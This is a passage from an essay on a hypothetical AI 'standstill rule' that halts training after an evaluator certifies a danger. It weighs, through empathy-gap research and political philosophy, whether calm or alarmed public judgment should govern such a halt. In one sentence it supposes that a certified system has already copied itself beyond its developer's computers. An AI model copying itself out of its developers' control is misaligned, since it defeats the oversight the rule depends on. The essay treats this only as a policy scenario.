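On one reading of these events, alarm will produce demands that a rule written in calm times doesn't cover. The public's priorities in September went well beyond a temporary halt in training. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The standstill rule doesn't help a lorry driver whose employer buys a self-driving lorry during the 90 days. It also doesn't stop anyone from building data centres, which is where opposition measurably grew.

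This is suggestive, but most of these demands may have been just as strong in the spring. The drafters of a rule can fail to foresee what people want because they didn't ask. To conclude that an empathy gap was the cause, we would need to know that the demands were new and that people hadn't expected to make them.

On the other reading, repeated incidents leave the public less alarmed than the rule assumed. Research on failed terrorist attacks gives some reason to expect this, since people came to think the attempts had been further from succeeding than they first believed. The steady answers to Quinnipiac and to the Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future would fit this reading, but they would fit equally well if hardly anyone had been alarmed to begin with. Polls in March and September can't distinguish a public that never reacted from one that was shocked in July and had calmed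 down by September.

A question asked monthly is a better test of fatigue. Only one has figures for both August and September, and it provides slight evidence against fatigue, because the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose three points as more incidents came to light. That rise is too small to rule out fatigue, and two months may be too short for it to set in.

The two readings could both be right at different times. The invented voter would bear $20 a month for a standstill when calm and $100 when alarmed, and she predicts $68. Suppose each new certificate alarms her half as much as the last. She would then bear $100 after the first certificate, $60 after the second, $40 after the third and $30 after the fourth. Her prediction is $32 too low the first time, and she may demand a stricter rule. By the fourth certificate it is $38 too high, and if a halt costs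 her $50 a month, she would rather repeal the rule than sit through another.

Nobody has measured how quickly alarm about AI fades, and halving is a guess chosen for convenience. The fourth certificate might also describe something far worse than the first. In that case, a voter who was calm because she had stopped listening after three halts would give a lower figure that was a poor guide to the value of the fourth halt.

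## What brings predictions closer to later preferences

The drafter of an emergency rule can try to make people's predictions more accurate or write the rule so that a wrong prediction does less damage. Psychologists have tested several ways to improve predictions, but most of these tests involved predictions about mugs and illness.

### A taste of the other state

One of the clearest successes came from giving people a mug of their own. Van Boven and colleagues gave students acting as buyers' agents $10 each to buy a mug from its owner. Each agent made a single offer and, if it was at least the owner's lowest price, kept the rest of the $10. Agents without a mug usually offer too little, so the researchers gave some agents one.

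Before bidding, all the agents imagined being owners and named the lowest price they would accept. Agents with a mug said $5.91 on average, and those without said $5.06. Agents with a mug also offered owners more ($6.24 against $5.36) and earned more. The difference in the agents' imagined selling prices statistically explained at least part of the difference in their offers.

Owners in earlier experiments had asked for about $7, so having a mug narrowed the gap between the price agents expected to ask and the price owners actually asked by roughly two-fifths. Imagining ownership had less effect. In an earlier experiment, agents who first pictured themselves as owners offered no more than those who didn't, although each group had only about ten people, too few to detect a modest benefit.

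An agent who owns a mug knows from experience what owning one is like, but nobody can briefly expose a voter to real danger to give her the same kind of knowledge. The closest substitute so far is to make people afraid or angry about something else, as with the film clips that made students' predictions about dancing more accurate.

The clips removed about two-thirds of the error, but they would probably have lowered the predictions even if the predictions had already been too low. Similarly, a frightening film shown before a vote on the standstill rule could move voters towards what they would want in an emergency, or well past it. The rule's opponents would also have good reason to call the film manipulative.

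### Thinking about adaptation

Other exercises are meant to correct the opposite mistake, expecting a bad situation to keep feeling as bad as it did at first. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) had people recall an upsetting event in their own lives and consider how their feelings about it had changed. *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values* (McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain, 2010) reports that people then gave higher ratings to the quality of life of someone with paraplegia.

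People can give a higher rating without giving anything up, so later experiments made them choose between things they valued. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) asked 359 people to weigh saving the lives of healthy people against saving the lives of people with paraplegia. In one version, the patients already had paraplegia, and in the other they would develop it. Half of the participants first did an exercise about their own ability to adapt.

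The exercise raised the value people placed on saving either kind of patient. It also brought the two values to within 2% of each other, which suggests that people had been thinking mainly about the shock of becoming paralysed. But both increases were only just statistically significant.

A larger follow-up, *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008), found that the exercise made no difference to how 1,117 people valued four chronic conditions. The researchers suspect that the exercise changes how people think an illness would feel without changing what they would give up to avoid it. The follow-up also used different questions, about risks to people's own lives and years of life they would sacrifice, so the two results may not conflict. The first result may also have been due to chance.

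Hearing from patients may work better than thinking about one's own past. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns. Participants chose between 25 years in a described state of ill health and a shorter life in full health. If 20 healthy years seemed as good as the 25, the state was worth 20/25, or 0.8. Half of the participants valued three such states, listened to recordings of three people explaining how they had adapted to rheumatoid arthritis, and then valued the states again. Their values rose for most of the states.

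The other half heard the recordings first. Their values did not differ significantly from the first group's second answers, so people weren't just changing their answers to please the interviewer. However, all three patients on the recordings had adapted. Hearing three patients who hadn't adapted might have lowered the values, so we can't conclude from the rise that the new values were more accurate.

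Asking someone what they think also seems to work better than imagining it. In experiments, trying to take another person's perspective didn't reliably make guesses about their thoughts more accurate, but talking to them did. Nobody has lived through an AI standstill, so its drafters would have to ask people with related experience instead, such as engineers whose projects a regulator once suspended.

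If an adaptation exercise changed votes on the standstill rule, it could do so in either direction. It might weaken the opposition of an engineer who dreads being out of work, or the support of a voter who expects to be frightened for months. After the exercise, the voter might correctly predict that his fear will fade, even if the danger stays the same.

People may also adapt more slowly to some events than to others. Wilson and Gilbert describe a sequence in which people notice an event, react to it, explain it and then adapt to it. In their account, people are especially likely to notice events that affect them and that they don't understand. People might therefore adapt sooner to a certificate that identifies a faulty component than to one that lists the cause of the system's behavior as unknown.

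### Warnings and feedback

Telling people about a bias does little to remove it. The participants who judged the effects of icy water from memory couldn't correct for their current state even when the researchers told them to. Feedback helps only narrowly, since the agents who had learned what mug owners would accept again offered far too little when the object changed.

Reminders during the hot state have worked slightly better. Students who had lost a gamble kept closer to their planned bets when told to set their feelings aside, though the evidence for this was weak. A legislature could try something similar by opening an emergency debate with a reading of the predictions members made, when they passed the rule, about what they would want, so that they would at least have to explain what had changed.

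### What simulations leave out

Briefly simulating a disability can mislead people. In a 1972 experiment by Clore and Jeffery, people who had spent time in a wheelchair had a more favourable view of an experimenter who used a wheelchair and were more willing to volunteer for a related cause. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2012) found that such simulations also increased sympathy and liking for disabled people, but led participants to judge disabled people as less competent.

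Van Boven and colleagues' explanation is that simulating blindness gives someone an idea of becoming blind but not of living as a blind person. A sighted person in a blindfold bumps into the table, and takes the blindfold off long before she could learn to get around the kitchen. Reading a description of an illness can lead to the same mistake. As *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out, members of the public may respond to the onset of the illness, and so give it a lower value than people who have had it for years.

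A one-day crisis exercise for the standstill rule would have this fault. Participants could experience the arrival of the certificate and the first angry telephone calls, but not the tenth week, when news coverage has faded but the layoffs continue. They might demand powers that suit the first day but that the public would resent by the end of the halt. Officials who play frightened citizens for an afternoon could also end up with more sympathy for the public but less faith in its judgment.

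Repeating the exercise would create a different problem. Campbell and colleagues (2013) had people copy out a joke five times and found that repetition also dulls people's sense of how others will first react. People keep poor track of how their own feelings change, so they lose their sense of how they first reacted.

Specialists who had rehearsed an AI emergency 20 times could make this error when writing rules for a public that would face one for the first time. They might leave out the power to switch off the certified system, for example, because the demand for it no longer seemed urgent to them. We don't know how large the error would be, since people may not get used to a threat to life the way they get used to a joke. An easy precaution would be to include newcomers in every rehearsal and write down what they ask for in the first hour.

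Few organisers of crisis exercises or citizens' assemblies, on AI or any other hazard, appear to have asked participants what they expected to want and then compared this with what they wanted during a realistic simulation. Assembly organisers sometimes survey members before and after, but in between the members mostly hear and discuss evidence, so a change of mind is better evidence of learning than of the effect of alarm.

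Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask 400 people which response they would want after a certificate, put a random half of them through a realistic exercise, and then ask everyone again. If about half of each group supported a halt, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test could therefore detect a swing like the one in the dancing experiments, but not a small one.

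### Delay

Because none of these methods reliably corrects people's predictions, a rule also needs to allow for error. A delay before a new law takes effect protects mainly against the hot-to-cold gap. The invented alarmed voter expects that she will accept a cost of up to $52 a month once she is calm, but she will accept only $20. If a permanent ban on training costs her $35 a month, she will vote for it this week and regret it by spring. With a six-month delay and a second vote, she could vote to stop the ban once she is calmer, but if the danger is real, the delay means six months without the ban.

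The argument for giving shoppers a cooling-off period is that having many chances to buy makes a mistake more likely. The same argument applies to legislatures. Suppose a bill can pass only in weeks of alarm, which occur at random one week in ten. Over 20 weeks, the chance of at least one such week is about 88%. If the bill needs a second vote four weeks after the first, the chance that both votes fall in weeks of alarm is below 20%. Real alarm lasts longer than a week, so an actual delay would help less.

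The right waiting period depends on how long feelings last. Private feelings can fade in minutes, but public opinion on civil liberties took up to a year to settle after the Oklahoma City bombing and far longer after September 11. The second vote matters more than the wait, because people can stick with an answer they gave in fear after the fear has passed, as the funny-story experiment suggested.

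A delay between the certificate and the halt would do harm. It would give developers time to finish the dangerous training run, defeating the purpose of deciding in a calm year. It would make more sense to delay changes to the rule during a halt. For example, a repeal could take effect two weeks after it passed, unless the evaluator withdrew the certificate first.

### Expiry and review

An expiry date guards against fear that fades sooner than people expected, and against measures that outlast the reason for them. The invented voter who is alarmed for only the first 10 days of a 90-day halt would bear an average of about $29 a month over the whole halt. But over the first 30 days she would bear

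(10 × $100 + 20 × $20) / 30 = about $47 a month.

If the halt cost her $40 a month, she would find the first 30 days worthwhile but not the next 60, so a 30-day halt that the legislature could renew would suit her better than a fixed 90-day one. But an investigation might need 90 days however she feels, and a developer that expects a tired legislature to let the halt lapse can wait for that to happen.

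If the standstill rule itself expired every five years, its renewal would usually come up in a year without a crisis, when voters who underestimate how much they would want it in one might let it lapse. So an expiry date is safer on measures that a legislature adds during a crisis than on a rule it wrote beforehand.

With a scheduled review, the rule stays in force unless the legislature changes it. Members can lengthen or shorten the halt, so a review can correct an error in either direction. But its date influences the result, because people would be frightened on day 10 and bored or losing money by day 80. Reviews on both dates would show how far opinion had moved, but they would also bring more lobbying and more uncertainty for people out of work.

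Reviews would be more useful if the legislature had recorded what people expected to want, since people remember their own forecasts poorly.

### A higher vote to override

Requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to suspend a halt protects the halt from a sudden loss of support. The voter who expected to fear the machine but comes to fear a foreign rival would accept a cost of only $5 a month. If enough people felt as she did to produce a 55% majority for repeal, the halt would survive. It would also survive if the 55% had good evidence that the certificate was wrong, so the evaluator would need a quick way to withdraw the certificate.

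This safeguard would not stop a large swing in preferences shared across the legislature. If legislators behaved like the gamblers who could override their limits, they would vote four to one to continue training. If the higher threshold applied only to loosening the rule, a frightened legislature could still turn 90 days into a permanent ban by a single vote. Applying the threshold in both directions would prevent that but make a mistaken rule harder to improve.

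### A choice of responses

Drafters who can't predict whether alarm will make people want a stricter or milder halt could write several options into the rule. It might impose a 90-day halt by default but let the legislature choose 30 or 180 days instead, or order the developer to switch off the certified system. This guards against errors in both directions. It also helps when people expect one emotion and feel another, which the projection bias model doesn't cover.

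It also returns part of the decision to people in a hot state, who may spend days arguing over the list. The list would influence their choice, as the options offered did in the September 2026 polls about pausing AI. If the drafters added "slow down" as an option in the standstill rule, a legislature might well pick it, even if most members would have kept the full halt had the only alternative been nothing.

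## Whose judgment should count: the calm citizen's or the alarmed citizen's

When people want one thing while calm and another while alarmed, the difference alone doesn't show which preference is right. Van Boven and colleagues make this point about end-of-life decisions. They cite Bryce and colleagues (2004), who asked people how much of their lives they would give up for a better death, such as one with less pain. The median answer was 21.6 months among people under 40 and zero among those over 40. The younger people may have failed to imagine how much those months would come to matter to them, but the older people may have been too afraid of dying to think about how badly they might die.

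Van Boven and colleagues add that the two possible mistakes cause different harms. A patient who gets treatment she doesn't want may suffer needlessly, but doctors can relieve suffering. If she doesn't get treatment she wants, she may die. That is a reason to treat in doubtful cases, whichever preference is right. A similar argument seems to favour halting AI training, because developers can restart a training run but can't reverse a catastrophe. But some harms of a halt are also permanent, such as deaths that a delayed medicine would have prevented.

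In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, a goddess warned Ulysses about the Sirens. Voters have no such adviser, so they need another reason to prefer one judgment to the other.

### Trusting the calm judgment

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made Ulysses the standard example of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to Verbeek (2007), Elster recommends self-binding because he doubts that people can choose against what they prefer at the time. If Elster is right, Ulysses had to be tied to the mast because a firm resolution would not have saved him.

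Elster also proposed a way to identify the authentic self, as Schelling (1982) describes in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. One self usually plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster took this as a reason to side with the planner. This criterion seems to favour voters who write a standstill rule in a quiet year, but it would also favour frightened voters who pass a permanent ban, because they too are planning ahead and want to restrain their calmer future selves.

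In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defended binding rules without assuming that anyone panics. He asked how people can govern themselves under a constitution that an earlier generation made hard to change. As Kis (2009) summarizes his answer in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, individuals can't act as a group until they agree on how to make decisions, and if they could easily reopen that agreement, they would struggle to decide anything else. Fixed rules can therefore help later generations govern themselves.

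The standstill rule would help in this way by settling who evaluates an AI system and what counts as a trigger. But the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied to Holmes that agreeing on a procedure is different from ruling out particular decisions. A law requiring the legislature to vote within three days of a certificate would also settle the procedure but leave the decision open. Holmes's argument supports that law at least as well as it supports a 90-day halt.

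Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gave psychological reasons for distrusting alarmed judgment in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Kahan describes several of them in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. When feelings are strong, people think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. They also fear losing what they have much more than they look forward to gains. As a result, Sunstein argues, frightened people overlook the harm that precautions can do. A voter who dreads an AI disaster may not think of the patients who would benefit from a medicine the halt delays, because nobody knows yet who they are.

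In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) says that people who know they may err can reduce the risk by adopting rules or delegating to others. The standstill rule does both, since voters fix the response in advance and leave the finding to an evaluator. But he favours careful calculation, and calm people don't necessarily calculate. In a quiet year, voters may treat an unlikely danger as impossible. Sunstein would give such decisions to experts whom politicians can't easily pressure, and those experts might reject a rule that calm voters had approved.

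Elster came to doubt that the Ulysses story fits constitutions. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) recalls his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, remarking that political actors never want to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

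The people who write binding rules are often not calm either. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) observes that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis, such as an economic collapse, a revolution or a defeat in war. Sweden's 1974 constitution is one of the few exceptions. If a legislature passed a standstill rule in the weeks after an AI scare, the rule's supporters could hardly defend it later as the judgment of a calm public.

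### Trusting the judgment of the moment

Voters on the day of the certificate can know everything the earlier voters knew, and they also know what the evaluator has found. They may know which company built the system, how it behaved and what other developers are doing. It would be odd to let the earlier voters, who lacked this information, overrule them.

But the earlier voters took some of this information into account. They decided what should happen if an evaluator certified a specified danger, so when an evaluator certifies exactly that danger, later voters learn only that the case has arisen. New information is a better reason to depart from the rule if the earlier voters hadn't allowed for it. For example, they may have assumed that a dangerous system would stay on its developer's computers, but the system certified as dangerous has already copied itself elsewhere.

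Alarm might also help people see what matters. In *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on whether it is fair and whether people agreed to it, and that emotions help people notice this. Indignation can alert them to a danger that a company has imposed without asking. She also cites the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio, who found that people who had lost their emotions through brain damage kept their intelligence but made poor practical and moral judgments.

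Roeser thinks officials should neither simply obey frightened people, which she calls the populist pitfall, nor ignore their emotions, which she calls the technocratic pitfall. As an example of the populist pitfall, she says that Germany's government decided to give up nuclear power immediately after the 2011 Fukushima accident, without any public debate. That overstates how sudden the decision was, because Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and a government ethics commission deliberated for about two months in 2011. Roeser proposes that people discuss what their emotions are about. A citizen whose anger turns out to rest on a false report has no good reason to extend the halt.

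Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that emotion helps people work out which attitude to a risk fits their values. After a school shooting, some people picture the dead children and become more worried about private guns. Others think of the staff who could have stopped the gunman if the law had let them carry guns, and become more worried about gun control. Kahan considers neither group irrational. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) conclude that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions.

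Kahan, working with Paul Slovic and others, tested his account against Sunstein's in an experiment on nanotechnology. About 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings about nanotechnology influenced judgments more among participants who already knew something about it, and among those who received information before giving their views. If emotion merely filled in for missing information, it should have mattered less to people who knew more.

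Kahan doesn't claim this settles the matter. People who know more may just be better at finding facts to support what they already feel. The values behind a fear can also be objectionable. Kahan discusses patients who calmly accept many larger risks of surgery but fear catching HIV from the surgeon, and suggests their fear expresses condemnation of people they associate with AIDS.

Stocker (2008), replying to Kahan, observes that the social values people express through emotions are typically available only in outline. People could be deeply afraid of an AI system without their fear showing whether they would prefer a 90-day or a 180-day halt. The blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) offers another defence of calculation, suggesting that arguing about costs and benefits helps to avoid cultural conflict. Citizens who dislike each other's values may still agree on how many days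 an investigation needs.

### Earlier wishes and a changed person

Some illnesses raise doubt about whether the person who made the earlier choice still exists. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease but was cheerful and enjoyed simple pleasures. He asked what doctors should do if, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia.

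Ronald Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the advance directive of Margo, who has dementia. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a whole life go well. Margo still has pleasures, but he argued that her earlier view of her life stands because she can no longer form a new one. Her present contentment doesn't withdraw the directive, in his view, because withdrawing it would take a decision she can no longer make.

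The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that Margo may have known little about dementia when she signed the document, and may have expected misery. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. If doctors withhold treatment, the present Margo dies, though she is enjoying herself and knows nothing of the document. Dresser also raised the possibility that someone whose memories and concerns have almost entirely changed is no longer the same person, in which case the document would be one person's instructions about another's life.

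Neither Dworkin's view nor Dresser's gives the calm vote much authority over alarmed citizens. A frightened voter keeps her memories and most of her values, and she can read the evaluator's report, so on Dworkin's view she can withdraw her earlier decision. Dresser would consider the voter's present interests, such as her safety and her job, although what the voter demands in a frightening week may not serve them. Dworkin's argument would favour the earlier vote only if alarm left people unable to understand the choice, which is rarely true of a whole electorate.

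### Approval afterwards

*Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes a passage in which Spinoza says Ulysses showed good sense when he later thanked his crew for refusing to untie him. The later-endorsement test makes such approval the standard, so the crew was right to keep Ulysses tied up if he approves once the song is over. Under this test, the judge is the person affected, who has been in both the hot and the cold state.

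James Madison made a similar argument when he defended the United States Senate in 1788. He warned, in a passage that Kahan quotes, that the people may call for measures they "will afterwards be the most ready to lament and condemn".

Schelling, an economist who studied self-control, explained why a person's later gratitude may not justify overruling him. He recalled a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to, but later bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this an easy case, but then noticed that if someone hurts one person to save another's life, the thanks of the person saved don't make it right. The Ahab who survives may be in a similar position towards the Ahab who suffered.

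Schelling then imagined thanking the people who had burned him, only to learn that his other leg needed the same treatment. He asked whether he would take back his thanks for fear that they would do it again. He concluded that he couldn't say whether an hour of extreme pain was more than life was worth. He was facing no pain when he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live.

Approval of a halt also depends on the outcome. People will probably be glad of it if the evaluator finds a serious fault on day 60, but they may call it a panic if the evaluator finds nothing. The decision was equally sensible either way, because nobody knew the result when the halt began. After September 11, people misremembered their own forecasts, so some who opposed a halt might likewise sincerely recall having supported it.

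The intervention itself can also produce the approval. An engineer who loses her job during the halt may find one she prefers and become grateful for a rule she hated. Schelling mentions a more extreme case, in which someone recaptures a member of a religious cult and tries to erase its teachings from his mind. If this works, the former member will probably be grateful, but he might have been just as grateful to anyone who helped him stay in the cult.

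A public could approve of either of two opposite decisions. Suppose 70% of people would endorse the halt after living through it, and 70% would endorse the cancellation if the legislature had cancelled the halt instead. The test would then support whatever the legislature did.

Pollsters could avoid some of these faults by asking people for their verdict after the fear has faded but before the investigation's findings are published. That wouldn't help legislators who have to act immediately, because they would have to predict later approval, and alarmed people make such predictions badly because of the hot-to-cold gap. Many people with bipolar disorder who support binding themselves have an advantage, since they can remember how they felt after earlier episodes.

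### A constitution and one person's resolve

In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, Waldron (1998) rejected the comparison between a constitution and Ulysses. Kis sets out Waldron's two main objections. The first is that Ulysses is one man, while a political community consists of many people who disagree in good faith. Suppose that 55% of voters approve the standstill rule and 52% later want to repeal it. This can happen without anyone becoming irrational, and some of the first voters may have died or moved away. There is no obvious reason to treat the first majority as expressing the community's real will and the second as temporarily irrational.

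Waldron's other main objection is that Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret the abstract principles of a constitution. An evaluator who has to decide whether an AI system poses a "danger specified in the rule" must also interpret. The evaluator's own judgment partly determines whether a halt begins, so the evaluator isn't simply carrying out the voters' orders.

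Waldron also thinks it presumptuous to expect later majorities to violate people's rights. He argues in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* that respecting people as holders of rights includes trusting their moral judgment. He accepts that a public can panic, but he thinks panics pass quickly enough that a delay before voting can deal with them.

That last claim can be tested against evidence. American opinion on giving up civil liberties shifted back within a year of the Oklahoma City bombing, but took more than five years to do so after September 11, longer than any practical delay would have lasted. But an opinion held for five years is hard to describe as a panic.

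Kis accepts that communities differ from Ulysses in these ways but still defends binding rules. He says Waldron's objections would also apply to parliaments, which Waldron supports, because members of parliament are a small minority of citizens who use their own judgment, and most citizens may disagree with them. Kis thinks people can have good reason to bind themselves to one procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions, even when everyone is perfectly rational.

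For the standstill, this means comparing an automatic halt with an open vote on the day. We can make this comparison without calling the alarmed public irrational, but it requires some agreement on which decisions were correct. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will probably disagree about that too.

Kis's defence doesn't fully answer the engineer who voted against the rule and loses her pay. *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutional commitment, argues that whether a person is committed is often outside her control. That may be so, but it doesn't show that a majority is entitled to commit her to this loss.

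Schelling identified a further difficulty with public promises. In law, a promise needs a recipient, who can release the person who made it. Voters who promise themselves a 90-day halt can therefore release themselves whenever they like. But if two countries promised each other a halt by treaty, each could hold the other to it.

### Experiences that people can't value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether a calm person can evaluate some future experiences at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but a human can't know what being a vampire is like, and the change would also alter the person's preferences. Paul argues that having a first child can be similar. People can't choose rationally by comparing how each life would feel, because they can't know how one of them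 would feel. They can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

If living through an AI emergency changes people this deeply, calm voters can't know what a halt will be worth to them on the day of the certificate. That weakens the case for binding later voters to the calm vote. It doesn't strengthen the alarmed voters' case much, because they have never lived through the tenth week of a halt or in a world where a rival has the most powerful AI.

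Paul's argument applies best to choices whose value depends on what the result feels like to experience. A voter doesn't need to know what an emergency feels like to care how many people it kills, so the argument doesn't affect much of the case for or against a halt. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also argues that people can treat their future values as uncertain and estimate them from other people's reports. There are plenty of such reports from parents, but none about a certified AI emergency.

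Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a way to decide when a person's values change over time. The value of an option is a weighted average of what it is worth to her past, present and future selves:

value = w₁ × past value + w₂ × present value + w₃ × future value, where the weights add up to 1.

The invented voter would bear $20 a month for a halt when calm and $100 when alarmed. On the day of the certificate, her past and future selves are calm and her present self is alarmed. If each self gets a third of the weight, the halt is worth ($20 + $100 + $20) / 3, or about $47 a month. If her present self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, it is worth $60. A halt costing $50 a month would therefore be worthwhile only under the second weighting.

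The result therefore depends mostly on the weights, and it is hard to say where they should come from. One possibility is to weight each state by the number of days it lasts. If she is alarmed for only 10 of the 90 days, the average is the $29 calculated earlier. But that treats a moment of clear insight as unimportant merely because it was brief. Pettigrew allows people to weight their selves differently. Decades earlier, Schelling thought that some conflicts within a person had no agreed weights and no internal referee to apply them. Even if a range of weights is reasonable, she has to choose within it on the day of the certificate, when she is alarmed.

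### The standstill rule in two cases

Suppose an evaluator issues a certificate and the 90-day halt begins. In one case, most citizens are so frightened of the system that they want the halt to last 180 days. In the other, they learn that a foreign rival is training a larger system and want to cancel the halt. The table shows what each position implies, along with a finding that could change that conclusion or weaken the argument for the position.

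| Position | Most people want 180 days | Most people want to cancel | Finding that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calm vote binds | End the halt after 90 days | Keep the halt | The voters who passed the rule were alarmed themselves |
| Present voters decide | Extend it | Cancel it | They are relying on a false report |
| Emotions inform a public debate | Extend it if people still want to after the debate | Cancel it if people still want to after the debate | Their feelings don't respond to accurate information |
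| Experts weigh the costs | Extend it if the extra days prevent more harm than they cause | Cancel it if the rival's lead is the greater danger | How much the investigation would learn, or how far ahead the rival is |
| An earlier wish binds only people who can no longer decide | Extend it | Cancel it | Alarm has left people unable to understand the choice |
| Present interests come first | Extend it if that would make people better off | Cancel it if that would make people better off | What people demand in an alarm doesn't serve them |
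| Later endorsement decides | Extend it if people will approve later | Cancel it if people will approve later | People approve of whatever happened |
| The majority decides after a short delay | Extend it | Cancel it | Panic outlasts the delay |
| The more reliable procedure binds | Follow the rule if it beats an open vote | Follow the rule if it beats an open vote | Which procedure has made fewer mistakes |

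The first row is less certain than it looks, because the calm voters may have meant 90 days as a minimum. In that case, extending the halt adds to their decision without overruling it. But if they chose 90 days to limit the harm to workers and developers, an extension does overrule it. A record of the original debate could show which they intended.

The same record matters in the second case. News that a rival is training a larger system gives voters a new reason to cancel the halt if the earlier voters assumed that every country would stop, but not if they discussed foreign rivals and approved the halt anyway. A treaty would make the difference clearer, because if a rival promised to halt and kept training, voters could cancel their own halt without breaking their promise.

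Pettigrew's method can match the judgment of a different self in each case, even with the same weights. Suppose that extending the halt costs the invented voter $50 a month. The extension is worthwhile if her alarmed self gets at least 37.5% of the weight, since 0.375 × $100 + 0.625 × $20 = $50. In the second case, because she fears the rival, her alarmed self would bear only $5 a month for a halt, compared with $20 when calm. If the halt costs $15 a month, keeping it is worthwhile only if her alarmed self gets no more than a third of the weight. If her alarmed self gets 35%, the method would reject the extension, as her calm self would, and cancel the halt, as her alarmed self would.

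Paul's argument doesn't settle either case. It matters most if people's views depend mainly on what living through the emergency would be like, and least if they depend on deaths and jobs. Interviews could help show which they depend on.

A simple test could show whether alarmed voters are responding to the evaluator's finding. If most of those who want 180 days drop the demand as soon as the evaluator withdraws the certificate, the finding was probably their reason. If they still want 180 days, they may be acting on fear or on other evidence of danger. To check for other evidence, officials could see whether voters drop the demand after the news about the rival is corrected. The results would affect how much weight the alarmed judgment deserves as evidence. They wouldn't settle whether a majority has the right to act on it, which for Waldron depends on how a democracy should handle disagreement.

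People who support a halt may be tempted to let alarmed citizens extend it but not cancel it, while opponents may be tempted to do the reverse. Neither side can justify this just by saying that calm people judge better or that alarmed people know more, because each claim applies to both extending and canceling. They need another reason, such as that one mistake would do more harm than the other, as Van Boven and colleagues described for patients. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be permanent and a rival's lead temporary has a reason to make the halt easy to extend and hard to cancel, while someone who thinks the rival's lead would be permanent has a reason to make it easier to cancel.
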